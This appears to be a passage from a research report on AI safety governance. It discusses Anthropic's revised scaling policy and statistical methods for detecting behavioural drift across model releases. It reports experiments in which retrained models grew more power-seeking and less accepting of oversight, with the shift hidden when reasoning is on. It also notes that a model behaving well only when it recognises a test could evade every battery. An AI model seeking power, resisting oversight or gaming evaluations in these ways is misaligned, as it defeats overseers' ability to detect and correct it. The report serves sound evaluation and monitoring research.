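Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, also defends it as the correction of a design error. He thinks nobody knew enough in 2023 to choose good binding commitments, and that the old policy gave the company a reason to avoid concluding that a model had crossed a threshold, since that would trigger costly safeguards or a pause. He also thinks goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He credits the old policy with Anthropic's progress against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around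 a model's safeguards. But he saw no way to secure the models against state-backed thieves in time without halting development, possibly for years.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had scolded a critic for not seeing that the conditions for a pause were "very clear", and Oliver Habryka, who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly instead of making it quietly just before a release, but he believes people should still trust the company less. He promises to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost.

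Mowshowitz's second article, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, examines the new text on its own merits. He objects that no model has to pass a gate before release, and that Anthropic itself decides whether its safety argument is strong. He also finds no commitment for the situation he considers most likely, in which Anthropic has no clear lead and a strong competitor has weaker safeguards.

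Williams and Freund, whose article does not represent GovAI's official view, at first reacted negatively but became more favourable. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer honesty about constraints to a commitment that Anthropic would not keep. They welcome the new risk reports and note that Anthropic has not lowered any existing protection. Their main worries are that Anthropic still grades its own progress and that other developers will weaken their policies without disclosing more. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, so a change at Anthropic could change what the industry considers normal.

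They also point out that Anthropic has changed its default. It used to start from strong future safeguards, which it might lower if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The default matters because Anthropic will often have poor information about its competitors.

Karnofsky and the more cynical of Mowshowitz's sources both suggest that the old promise would never have made Anthropic pause. If so, the revision removed only a false assurance. But Karnofsky's account of the jailbreak work shows that the policy changed the company's behavior when the goal was within reach, so dropping the commitment may also have removed some useful pressure.

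### Correcting a standard or giving up on it

The difficulty of meeting a standard can be a legitimate reason to change it, but it is not evidence that the danger is smaller. Reviewers should therefore first check whether the new information concerns the harm or the difficulty of preventing it. When Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard in version 2.2, it argued that weapons misuse would more likely come from many users with a jailbreak than from a stolen model, and that few employees could steal one anyway. This is the right kind of reason because it concerns the harm, although the timing invites suspicion because Anthropic activated the standard in the same month. For version 3.0, Anthropic argued from competition and feasibility.

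Reviewers can also ask whether the evidence could have led to a stricter standard. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It said the delay had improved the quality of the evaluations, and it extended the interval to six months. Comparing assessments done at three and six months could have supported either interval, but Anthropic's explanation included no such comparison. The company had also failed to design its tests in one area to show the safety buffer its policy required. It replaced that requirement with informal estimates because, it said, nobody could yet calculate such buffers reliably. In both cases Anthropic disclosed the lapse, judged the risk minimal, and loosened the rule.

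A company can discard a standard it has found to be wrong, but if the standard is right and out of reach, the company should keep it visible and report the shortfall. Version 3.0 partly does this, because its industry recommendations preserve much of the old ambition and outsiders can compare them with Anthropic's practice. However, the recommendations apply at the same capability thresholds as the company's own plans, so when versions 3.3 and 3.4 changed those thresholds, they also changed when the recommendations apply.

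By these criteria, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause mainly because the commitment was hard to meet. The decision may still have been right, if a pause by one company would have achieved nothing. But the decision was not based on a finding that the models were safer than Anthropic had thought, and reviewers should not treat the new policy as if it were.

Anthropic applies a similar test to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that accompanies the policy. It says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious just because it missed the goal, and it keeps old editions available. In April 2026 it replaced the goal of launching ambitious security research projects with more detailed goals because it had launched the projects. Its response to a missed goal will show more about whether it follows this rule. According to Mowshowitz's list, the original goals for 1 January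 2027 include world-class internal teams for attacking the company's own safeguards and fully automated investigation of attacks.

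## Measuring how far behaviour has shifted between two versions

Margins and allowances work only if reviewers can measure a change of a point or two. This is difficult because a model's answers to the same question vary, and the judge model that scores them makes mistakes. Kaplan's experiments with harmful medical advice used a test designed to separate real shifts from this noise. The test adapts a method that Kaplan (2026) had developed a month earlier, in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, to check whether cheaper ways of running a model make its answers worse.

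### Stems, batteries and pairs

The test is built from stems, each a question designed to reveal one disposition, such as whether the model would accept being stopped by its operator. A separate model rewrote each stem in six ways so that the result would not depend on a single wording. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) uses two terms from psychology for the kinds of consistency a tester needs to check. Test-retest reliability is how well the answers agree when the same prompt is repeated, and parallel-forms reliability is how well they agree when irrelevant details of the prompt change.

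Kaplan grouped the questions into three batteries and scored each separately. The self-interest battery has 30 stems and tests whether the model declines resources, access or autonomy that its task does not require. The oversight battery, also with 30 stems, tests whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. The third battery has 35 harmful requests from the public benchmark HarmBench, without paraphrases. A judge model sorts each reply into a category, and only one category counts as aligned, so a hedged answer is scored as not aligned. Drift is the difference, in percentage points, between two versions' shares of aligned replies.

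Both versions answer the same questions, and the reviewer subtracts one version's score from the other's on each question. This paired comparison removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing two models' overall scores can establish a difference only if it is about 11 points or more. Pairing the answers and averaging several attempts at each problem lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

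A model tends to answer the six paraphrases of a stem in similar ways, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence. The reviewer should first average the differences within each stem and then treat each stem as one observation. If *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the average differences on *n* stems, then:

drift = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

standard error = (standard deviation of the d values) / √n

In Kaplan's two main batteries, *n* is 30, although each has 180 differently worded questions. Counting every reply as independent would have understated the standard error by a factor of up to 1.7. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a larger effect in a reading test with many questions about each passage, where grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error. A well-known test for misalignment after narrow training has only eight questions, so even thousands of answers amount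 to eight observations.

### How much an unchanged model seems to change

In the null test, every version answered every question twice, and Kaplan compared the two sets of answers as if they came from different models, so the true difference was zero. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 configurations he tested, which is what chance would produce. A reviewer who ran this battery once on each of two identical models would therefore often see a gap wider than a 2-point margin.

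Most of this noise came from the tested models. When the judge scored 600 replies a second time, it gave 98.5% of them the same label. In the self-interest comparisons that Kaplan broke down, the judge accounted for between 2% and 16% of the variability. A better judge would therefore add little precision, and Kaplan recommends adding stems instead.

Asking each question more often also helps, but with diminishing returns. In the comparison with the largest shift, about 75% of the variance of a single paired reply came from the model's randomness and the judge, and 25% came from real differences between questions. Averaging the 12 paired replies for each stem reduces the first part from 75 points to about 6, but may leave all 25 points of the second. If so, more repeats would help very little, while new stems would reduce both parts. If two versions behave alike on every question, the second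 part is near zero and repeats are nearly as useful as new stems.

The earlier study included a second null test to check the testing software. A small model drafted text and the main model accepted or replaced each piece, under a rule that leaves the main model's pattern of answers mathematically unchanged. Any difference in quality therefore had to come from a fault in the experiment, and Kaplan found two defects this way during development. A company could run a similar test by putting the version already in use through its whole release review, labelled as a candidate.

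Scores also depend on hardware and server settings. The unmodified Qwen's self-interest score varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. Adding more stems cannot remove such an offset, so the old and new versions need to run on the same server.

### Drift in known doses

A test that reads zero when nothing has changed must also detect real changes. To check this, Kaplan retrained two open models on 6,000 medical questions, replacing a chosen share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. He kept the questions and the amount of training the same. The models were Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before it answers, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which cannot. He measured drift against the same model retrained only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of retraining.

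With reasoning on, Qwen's share of aligned answers on self-interest fell from 96.6% to 84.5% when it was trained only on harmful advice, a drop of 12.1 points (95% interval 7.9 to 16.5). It refused 62.3% of the harmful requests, compared with 78.6% after training on correct advice and 87.1% before any retraining. Its oversight score fell by less than 3 points, which Kaplan treats as only suggestive.

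A single overall score would have hidden the change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven dispositions together, and the model trained on harmful advice scored 2.6 points lower overall, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4. But self-interest had fallen by about 18 points and oversight acceptance by about 16, though the second result was borderline. Picking the two largest of seven shifts exaggerates them, so Kaplan wrote new stems for the main experiments. The self-interest effect persisted but shrank from about 18 points to 12.

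Other work supports separate scores. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight models and found that models with similar overall rates could have very different profiles. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one component of a hosted model's bias halved while another held steady, although the model's identifier had not changed. Ordinary quality can also shift unevenly. When Kaplan compressed an older Qwen model to 3 bits per weight, its score on a seven-point scale fell by 0.09 points on simple arithmetic and 1.11 on hard mathematics and programming problems.

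### Reasoning on and off

The table shows drift in points, measured against the model trained on correct advice. The two medical rows give the share of new medical questions that each model answered harmfully. The last row gives a reading of Qwen's internal activity as a percentage of the full shift.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest: Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
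| Self-interest: Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Self-interest: Llama | not trained | not trained | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Oversight: Qwen, reasoning off | −1.7 | −2.8 | −10.1 | −19.7 | −17.2 |
| Harmful medical answers: Qwen, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers: Qwen, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
| Internal power-seeking reading: Qwen | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

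With reasoning on, Qwen seemed to resist the harmful training data until it made up 90% of the total, but with reasoning off, the same model's behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. At 75% harmful data, a reviewer who tested only with reasoning on would have found no detectable change, even though behaviour with reasoning off had shifted by 30 points.

A little reasoning hid most of this drift. When Kaplan capped the reasoning at 256 tokens (word fragments), the drift at 75% harmful fell from 20.9 points to 4.7, although the cap usually cut the model off before it finished. He also replaced the reasoning with a string of dots as filler, which reduced the drift from 22.9 points to 14.9, but most of the filler results were within the noise.

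Misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer occurred in less than 2% of the self-interest replies that Kaplan checked, so the model does not seem to have been planning misconduct and then hiding it. He suggests that the training mainly changed how the model answers directly, because the training examples contained no reasoning, and that reasoning before answering may also restore the influence of its original safety training. Part of the effect arises because reasoning pushed every version towards a perfect score, which left less room for differences, but this cannot explain the full 30 points. Kaplan has not yet tested the first explanation by retraining a model on the same advice with reasoning included.

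Turning reasoning off does not always make a test stricter. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested four sizes of an earlier Qwen model with the weights unchanged. All four gave a larger share of unsafe answers with reasoning on, although the difference in the largest was not statistically significant. In the second smallest, the share rose from 31.7% to 40.8%. These results are compatible with Kaplan's, because they measure the level of safety in released models, while Kaplan measured the change after retraining. Given both sets of results, a reviewer has no reason to treat either setting as the safe choice, so each version needs testing in both.

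Two details of the settings can distort the comparison. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) finds that models may go on producing reasoning-like text when told not to, so a tester should read some outputs to confirm that reasoning is off. Reviewers must also decide what to do when a model uses up its token limit before answering. In his main experiments, Kaplan discarded such attempts and asked again. When he instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the model trained on 75% harmful advice showed a detectable drift of 4.4 points. The change may have been larger in the longest deliberations, which the first procedure discarded.

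### Reading the activations

A developer can also look inside the model at its activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a prompt. Some traits correspond roughly to directions in the space of these numbers. Kaplan used the method from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026), which covers seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and openness to correction.

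To find the direction for a trait, Nghiem and colleagues give the original model five system prompts that express the trait and five that contradict it, each paired with the same 30 questions. If *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ are the average activations in the two cases, the direction is their difference, scaled to length 1:

d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

They then run 115 neutral prompts through the old and new versions and measure how far the average activation has moved along that direction:

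shift = (h_new − h_old) · d

A statistical model uses the seven shifts to predict how often the retrained model will give misaligned answers, and the monitor raises a flag if the prediction exceeds 6%. On 468 checkpoints from training data not used to calibrate it, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. The full profile matters here too, because two Llama models that had moved equally far along the main axis of change gave misaligned answers 4.0% and 29.2% of the time.

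In Kaplan's experiments, the power-seeking reading rose with the share of harmful training data and agreed well with Qwen's answers when reasoning was off. When 75% of the data was harmful, both had reached 71% of their full shift. This agreement is less surprising than it looks, because Kaplan took the readings before the model began reasoning. The readings measure what the training changed, but do not predict what the model will say after reasoning.

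A large reading also doesn't always mean that the model has become less aligned. Retraining Qwen on correct advice did not make it less aligned on self-interest, yet it shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as much as the harmful content did. Two training runs on identical data could differ by about a fifth of the full shift on some traits. A developer who sees a large reading should therefore compare it with the reading from a model retrained on harmless data. Nghiem and colleagues also warn that a new architecture or training method may require recalibration. Outside reviewers seldom have access to activations, but Kaplan's results suggest that they can recover much of the same information by testing with reasoning off.

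### How many questions a 2-point shift needs

Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as the smallest shift that a test at the usual 5% level would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the 5% level and 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of stems, a battery that can detect *D* points with 30 stems needs this many to detect 2 points:

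n = 30 × (D / 2)²

| Self-interest comparison | Detectable with 30 stems | Stems needed for 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% harmful against correct advice | 3.2 points | 77 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% harmful against correct advice | 8.0 points | 480 |
| Llama, prudent financial advice against correct medical advice | 8.3 points | 517 |

The first comparison needs fewer stems because the model gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, so its answers varied little. With reasoning off, the test needs 480 stems, six times as many. At two answers to each of six paraphrases, that makes 5,760 answers from each version. Collecting the answers is easy, but somebody also has to write 480 questions whose right answer no reasonable reviewer would dispute.

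The harmful-request battery is much less sensitive. With 35 questions, it could detect only drifts of at least 21.7 points in the second comparison, and detecting a 2-point drift would take about 4,100 questions. Fewer would be enough for a model that nearly always refuses, but if a company applies a 2-point margin to refusals using a few dozen test requests, the result will still mostly reflect chance.

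### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce it. When a test finds no significant difference, either the versions behave alike or the test was too small to detect the difference. Three of Kaplan's self-interest comparisons show how much nonsignificant results can differ.

| Comparison | Measured drift | 90% interval | Shown to be within ±5 points? |
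|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% harmful against correct advice | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.9 | Yes |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% harmful against correct advice | −4.7 | −9.2 to +0.3 | No |
| Llama, correct advice against unmodified | −2.2 | −8.6 to +4.2 | No |

None of these differences is significant, but the true loss in the second comparison could be as large as 9 points, and there is good reason to think the loss was real. The same model gave harmful answers to 8% of new medical questions, compared with none after correct training, and its self-interest score was down by 15 points at the next dose. A reviewer who recorded "no change" would have approved a model that had started to give dangerous advice.

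The remedy is an equivalence test, which works like a non-inferiority trial in both directions. The reviewer chooses the largest difference that would not matter, *m*, and tests two claims: that the new version scores lower than the old one by at least *m*, and that it scores higher by at least *m*. If the reviewer can reject both, the versions are equivalent within ±*m*. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −*m* and +*m* gives the same answer. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests uses a 5% significance level.

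Reviewers can also report the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval, as Kaplan does. For the first row it is ±2.9 points, so even the most precise of his three comparisons could not have established that the difference was within 2 points. He had treated 5 points as "no effect" when planning the experiments but did not formally fix that bound before the measurements. A release review should fix its bound in advance, as *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends, because otherwise the team can choose whatever range the new model fits.

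A reviewer needs about 9% more stems to show that an unchanged model is within ±2 points, with an 80% chance of success, than to detect a 2-point shift. That means 84 stems instead of 77 with reasoning on, and about 525 instead of 480 with it off. For ordinary right-or-wrong questions, *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) calculates the number needed from the share of questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. At a share of 12%, the median in a collection of 1,707 comparisons, the formula gives 1,855 questions, or 7,722 if the reviewer ignores the fact that both versions answered the same questions. However, the formula assumes an 80% chance of passing each of two tests, one for each end of the range, so an unchanged model would pass both only 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 2,570 questions. If the versions really differ by a point, the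 reviewer needs many more, because only one point of the margin is left.

Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none came with a margin stated in advance. Even a proper test of average accuracy can miss changes in individual answers. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. A reviewer should therefore report how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, as well as the net difference.

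A very large test can have the opposite result, establishing that a loss is real but within the margin. A reviewer may accept that loss for one update, but it still counts towards the total allowance.

### Limits of the method

Kaplan's choice of reference suits his question better than a release reviewer's. He wanted to know the effect of the harmful content, so he compared retraining on it with retraining on correct advice. A reviewer has to know how far the new model is from the one in use, whatever caused the change. With reasoning off, Qwen's refusal rate for harmful requests was 31 points lower after training on correct advice than before. Kaplan's main results exclude this drop by design. He did not plan the comparison and the battery was small, but the drop exceeds the 23 points that the battery could detect.

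He argues that the judge need not be more capable than the model, because its errors are the same for both versions and cancel out. They cancel completely only if the model has not changed. If a judge recognizes a share *h* of bad answers and wrongly condemns a share *f* of good ones, then:

measured shift = (h − f) × true shift

Kaplan's judge for medical advice flagged 77% of answers known to be harmful and none of the correct ones. At that rate, a real loss of 2 points would be measured as 1.5, and the true rate of harmful answers would be about 70% rather than the 54% in the table. A null test cannot reveal this problem, because zero multiplied by 0.77 is still zero. Reviewers need a sample of human-labelled answers to detect it. If all the new misbehaviour falls into a category that the judge never flags, the measured shift is zero.

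The questions also looked like tests, with two judge models rating them about 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from one. Answers to the self-interest stems that looked most like tests drifted as much as answers to the others, which suggests that recognizing a test did not distort these results. But none of the models had a reason to hide its drift, and a model that behaved well only when it recognized a test could pass every battery. The questions were also all in chat format, and Kaplan cites earlier research in which a model looked aligned in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

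Finally, he studied two models with 8 and 9 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial systems, and deliberately shifted their behaviour with data known to be harmful. He did only one training run for most doses, so the jump at 90% might appear at a different dose if the series were repeated. He did not test any provider updates, which combine many smaller changes. The null test, the pairing and the equivalence bounds should work equally well for those updates, but the size of the hidden shift and the dose at which it becomes visible may differ.

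## Detecting a slow trend across many versions

A company can measure every release carefully, compare it with the one before, and still miss a steady decline. Suppose it asks each release 2,000 independent test questions and counts harmful answers. The first version fails on 2.0% of them, and the true failure rate rises by 0.2 points with every release. The standard error of one score is:

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 2,000) = 0.0031, or 0.31 points

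The difference between two such scores has a standard error of 0.44 points, so a rise of 0.2 is less than half a standard error. The usual 5% test requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors. It will detect an increase in only 5 or 6% of comparisons, when noise happens to push the difference past that threshold. Because this would happen in 2.5% of comparisons even if nothing had changed, the reviewer has little reason to take the occasional alarm seriously.

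By the tenth release the failure rate has doubled to 4.0%. The gap from the first version is 3.7 standard errors, which chance alone would produce about once in 5,000 comparisons. The evidence was available throughout, but only to a reviewer who kept comparing new releases with the first version. A reviewer can detect the trend sooner by using the scores from all the releases in between.

### Three control charts

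Factories have long had this problem with machines that slowly go out of adjustment, and engineers deal with it by plotting measurements on control charts. *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, a set of lecture notes by Maghsoodloo (2013), recommends one type mainly for gradual shifts and trends. All three types described here start by expressing each score *x*ᵢ as a distance from the baseline μ, in units of the standard error σ:

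yᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / σ

A Shewhart chart raises an alarm when a single *y* is above 3 or below −3. It tests each score separately, so ten slightly bad scores in a row don't raise an alarm.

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives the newest score a weight λ and lets older scores fade:

zᵢ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)zᵢ₋₁, starting from z₀ = 0

It raises an alarm when *z* is further from zero than L × √(λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)²ⁱ]). Common settings are λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938.

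The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the excess over a small allowance *k* and never goes below zero:

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k), starting from C₀ = 0

The alarm sounds when *C* exceeds a threshold *h*. The allowance *k* is usually half the shift the reviewer wants to catch quickly, so *k* = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard error. This one-sided version detects only increases, but a second sum can detect decreases.

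The table shows the EWMA and a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 for the example, assuming every release scored exactly its true rate.

| Release | Failure rate | *y* | EWMA (alarm limit) | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.64 | 0.13 (0.59) | 0.14 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 1.28 | 0.36 (0.75) | 0.92 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 1.92 | 0.67 (0.84) | 2.33 |
| 4 | 2.8% | 2.56 | 1.05 (0.89) | 4.39 |
| 5 | 3.0% | 3.19 | 1.48 (0.93) | 7.08 |

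The first release contributes 0.64 − 0.5 = 0.14 to the CUSUM. The fifth contributes 3.19 − 0.5 = 2.69, which raises the sum from 4.39 to 7.08, past the threshold. Real scores scatter around these values, and if the noise is normally distributed, the CUSUM signals after about 4.6 releases on average and by the fifth in nearly 90% of cases. The EWMA crosses its limit at the fourth release.

The plain Shewhart chart does just as well here. Its *y* passes 3 at the fifth release, and the average is about 4.5. Any chart that measures from the first version will soon show a trend that keeps climbing, so most of the benefit in this example comes from the fixed baseline. The CUSUM is much better when a decline stops early. If the failure rate rose by one standard error, to 2.3%, and stayed there, a Shewhart chart would take 44 releases on average to detect the change, and a CUSUM would take about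 10.

A CUSUM also wouldn't help if the reviewer fed it the change since the previous version. Each entry would be at most 0.44 standard errors, which is less than the allowance, so at the true rates the sum would stay at zero for all ten releases.

### False alarms and fifty traits

The average run length is the average number of checks before a chart raises an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. The figures below come from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, and apply to charts that detect both increases and decreases.

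| True shift, in standard errors | Shewhart | EWMA | CUSUM | CUSUM with head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 40 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

The Shewhart chart detects large, sudden shifts slightly faster than an ordinary CUSUM, and many engineers run both. With the head start in the last column, the sum begins at half the threshold instead of zero. This causes few extra false alarms and is useful just after a repair, in case the repair did not work.

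A CUSUM that watches only for increases gives a false alarm about once in 930 releases. A company that charts fifty unrelated traits will have one about every 19 releases, or every four days at Cursor's rate of a checkpoint every five hours. People who see that many false alarms learn to dismiss them. To prevent this, the reviewer can raise the threshold, *h*. The time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially with *h*, so raising it from 5 to about 8.9 brings the rate across all fifty charts back to about one in 930 releases. In the ten-release example, the chart then signals at the sixth release instead of the fifth. The added delay is longer for a small, stable shift of one standard error, which would take about 18 releases to detect instead of 10.

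Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that any chart with a finite run length eventually raises an alarm, even if nothing ever changes. In that case, a reviewer who waits for an alarm and then reports it will report only false discoveries. They propose limiting the error in proportion to the expected monitoring time. A reviewer who tolerates a 5% chance of a false report over 20 releases would allow 0.05/20 = 0.0025 per release, which implies an average of at least 400 releases before the first false alarm. One of their procedures also requires less evidence to flag each trait when there is evidence of change in several. That suits model updates, since one round of retraining often shifts several traits together.

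### Change since the last version and since the baseline

*RADE* proposes measuring the share of requests on which consecutive versions choose a different outcome. Its stated purpose is only to make silent changes visible and point reviewers to the requests they need to inspect. According to *RADE*, the statistic misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same, so reviewers also need to score correctness.

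The share of requests whose pass/fail result changes between consecutive versions is a poor signal for a slow trend. Suppose that in the ten-release example the old failures persist and each update adds four new ones per 2,000 requests. The share is then 0.2% every time, so a control chart would show the flat line of a stable process while the failure rate doubled. Random failures can also hide the trend. If a model fails on 2% of requests at random, two runs of the same version will give different results on 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.9% of them, which hides a change of 0.2%. The reviewer therefore also needs the same statistic measured against the fixed baseline, and the net change in failures, which shows whether they are rising or falling.

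A reference that moves more slowly than one version at a time has a similar weakness. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five AI agents that learned from one another's answers, and one agent began to give bad answers. They set the chart's limits from the last 200 rounds. When the bad agent changed over ten rounds, the chart showed it clearly. When it changed over 800, the limits shifted with the behaviour and the chart raised few alarms, although the other agents' accuracy ended up lower than after the sudden change. Fixed limits kept flagging the agents' ordinary learning. A CUSUM with a recent reference faces the same trade-off, and Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can avoid it.

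Reviewers of model releases can keep the reference fixed except when they re-base it to accept a legitimate change, because somebody knows which changes the company intended. *Recursive Governance* requires an agent to be suspended until it has passed validation on a new model, and allows no waiver for the two highest-risk tiers. But it also requires a new baseline for each model, which would make a chart restart from zero at every release.

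### Tests that allow any number of looks

An ordinary 5% significance test has a 5% false-alarm rate only for a single comparison. A reviewer who compares ten successive releases with the baseline has up to a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that somebody who keeps checking the result as data arrive is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

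A confidence sequence avoids this by widening the interval at each look, so that all the intervals, however many there are, contain the true values with 95% probability. The simplest version divides the permitted error among the looks, much as approval policies divide theirs among candidates. Look number *k* receives:

αₖ = 6α / (π²k²)

These shares add up to α even over an endless series. At the tenth look, with α = 5%, the interval extends 3.6 standard errors on either side. The expected gap in the example is 3.7 standard errors, so the interval just excludes zero. This method detects the trend several releases later than the CUSUM does, partly because each interval uses only the latest score and the baseline.

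Statisticians have a more powerful approach, which treats testing as betting. The reviewer starts with one unit of money and bets that the failure rate is 3% instead of 2%. Every failure multiplies the money by 0.03/0.02 = 1.5, and every pass multiplies it by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. If the true rate is 2%, the bets are fair:

0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × (0.97/0.98) = 1

By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20 in a fair game is at most 1 in 20. The reviewer can therefore check the running total after every answer, stop whenever it reaches 20 times the stake, and still have a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Statisticians call this running total an e-process.

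In the example, the money falls to about 0.06 after two releases, because 2.2% and 2.4% are closer to 2% than to 3%. It then recovers and passes 20 during the fifth release's questions, about when the CUSUM signals. This simple bet loses money during quiet periods, so if ten unchanged releases came first, the alarm would sound at about the tenth release of the decline instead of the fifth. A CUSUM does not carry such losses forward, because it cannot fall below zero. Dandapanthula and Ramdas use e-detectors, a family of methods that includes one form of CUSUM and remains sensitive to late changes. E-detectors guarantee a minimum average run length instead of a lifetime limit on false alarms.

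Several groups have applied these tests to language models. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) send the same prompts to a fixed baseline model and the current one, score both answers, and train a small neural network to bet on the difference. The reviewer can set a tolerance so that small shifts do not trigger an alarm. The researchers removed the safety training from three open models, saving ten checkpoints of each during the process. With zero tolerance and up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the least altered Llama checkpoints nearly 80% of the time, with false alarms below 5%. Because the baseline stays fixed, the test can measure cumulative drift, but the experiments compared pairs of models rather than a long series of releases.

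Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested what happens without such protection. A test repeated at every new observation gave a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. A method related to the CUSUM, calibrated on separate data, kept false alarms to 8% but caught a subtle real change only 8% of the time. A betting test caught the same change 97% of the time. The change was in the judge model rather than the product, but the statistical problem is the same.

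Zhou and colleagues let the auditor choose each new question based on earlier answers, as a person looking for faults would. Their tests sometimes reach a conclusion after 20 observations. The tests check whether a model falls below a set standard on any sizeable group of cases, so they do not measure change.

### What breaks the methods

The charts are calculated as if the baseline were exact, but the company has only measured it. If the first version scored 1.7% by chance when its true rate was 2.0%, every later release would look one standard error worse than it was, and a CUSUM would raise an alarm after about ten releases even if the model never changed. An error in the other direction would hide a real decline. Because every later comparison depends on the baseline, the company should use more questions to measure it than it uses for any single release. With 20,000 questions, the baseline's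 standard error falls to 0.10 percentage points.

A baseline can also already include the decline. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning in long conversations deteriorated from the first turn, before the reference period meant to define normal behaviour. The study also set CUSUM thresholds on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to two other models, where they detected 6 and 1 of 18 declining conversations. Reviewers should therefore set thresholds from null tests on their own model.

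Treating correlated questions, such as paraphrases, as independent makes the standard error too small. Kaplan cites research that found standard errors in typical evaluations to be 40 to 60% too small. If the true noise is twice what the reviewer assumes, a one-sided CUSUM that should give a false alarm every 930 releases gives one about every 27. Scores from live traffic are even less independent. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) recommends methods designed for dependent data because users adapt to earlier answers, and because tools and feedback shape later requests.

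Even a measure of a single trait can miss changes that offset each other, for example if a model becomes more careless about medical questions and more careful about legal ones. Li simulated a loss of quality confined to one topic and one scoring criterion. A monitor that pooled the topics never detected the loss, whatever share of answers it sent to the better judge, while separate monitors did. More monitors produce more false alarms, so the reviewer has to choose the divisions where an undetected loss would do the most harm.

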